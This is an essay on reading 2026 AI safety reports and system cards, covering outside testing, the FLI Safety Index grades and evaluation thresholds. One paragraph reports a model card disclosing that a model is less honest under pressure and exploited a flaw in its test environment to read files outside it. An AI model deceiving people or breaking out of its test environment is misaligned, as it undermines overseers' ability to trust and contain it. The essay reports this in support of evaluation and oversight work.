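The claims have become easier to defend, though the tests haven't necessarily improved. A few months after his criticism, Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies no longer had to show that strong test results meant a model was harmless, which was the weakest part of the 2025 reports. Readers of a 2026 report should therefore spend more of their time on the safeguards.

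Outside checks have improved too. SecureBio now publishes some of its reports on models it tests before release, including one on GPT-5.5, independently of the developers, so readers can compare these reports with the developers' summaries. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports went further by drawing on unpublished evidence.

Developers have also become more willing to report bad news prominently. In the opening pages of its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It also discloses that the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Whatever the reason for the change, this is better presentation than in the previous card, which Simula criticized.

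For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. Their overall grades had stayed the same or fallen since winter 2025.

| Developer | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
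| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |

The overall grades also cover subjects like whistleblowing and military use, so they don't measure the reports directly. Still, the experts had more recent evidence than the 2025 studies and didn't see a large improvement. They praised Anthropic's elicitation and OpenAI's external testing but recommended that all three developers set more measurable thresholds.

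Reports have become longer. In the blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a regular reader of these documents says Anthropic's June card is 319 pages long and admits to skipping parts. Length can help a specialist who needs the details of one test, but it makes the argument harder for everyone else to follow. If a developer adds 20 benchmarks without saying what any result would mean, readers get more evidence but no explanation of it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results in a standard form, warns that developers may pass off complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing.

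Anyone with limited time should therefore start with the developer's verdict and work backwards to the evidence it cites. If the verdict on biology cites three of 33 tests, those three deserve more attention than the rest. If it cites none, a long appendix of results does not make the verdict better supported.

On balance, the best reports from 2026 are more candid and more open to outside checks than those from mid-2025. But developers still often don't say what evidence would have changed their conclusions. Google DeepMind, for example, has not published its alert threshold for AI research.

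Anthropic argues that it can't yet specify the right evaluations far ahead. That is a fair objection to binding thresholds, but not to explaining in advance which results would be worrying. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would suggest the risk is substantially higher than they expect, and revise it openly as they learn more. If a model then produces those results and the developer still calls it safe, readers will know which decision the developer needs to explain.
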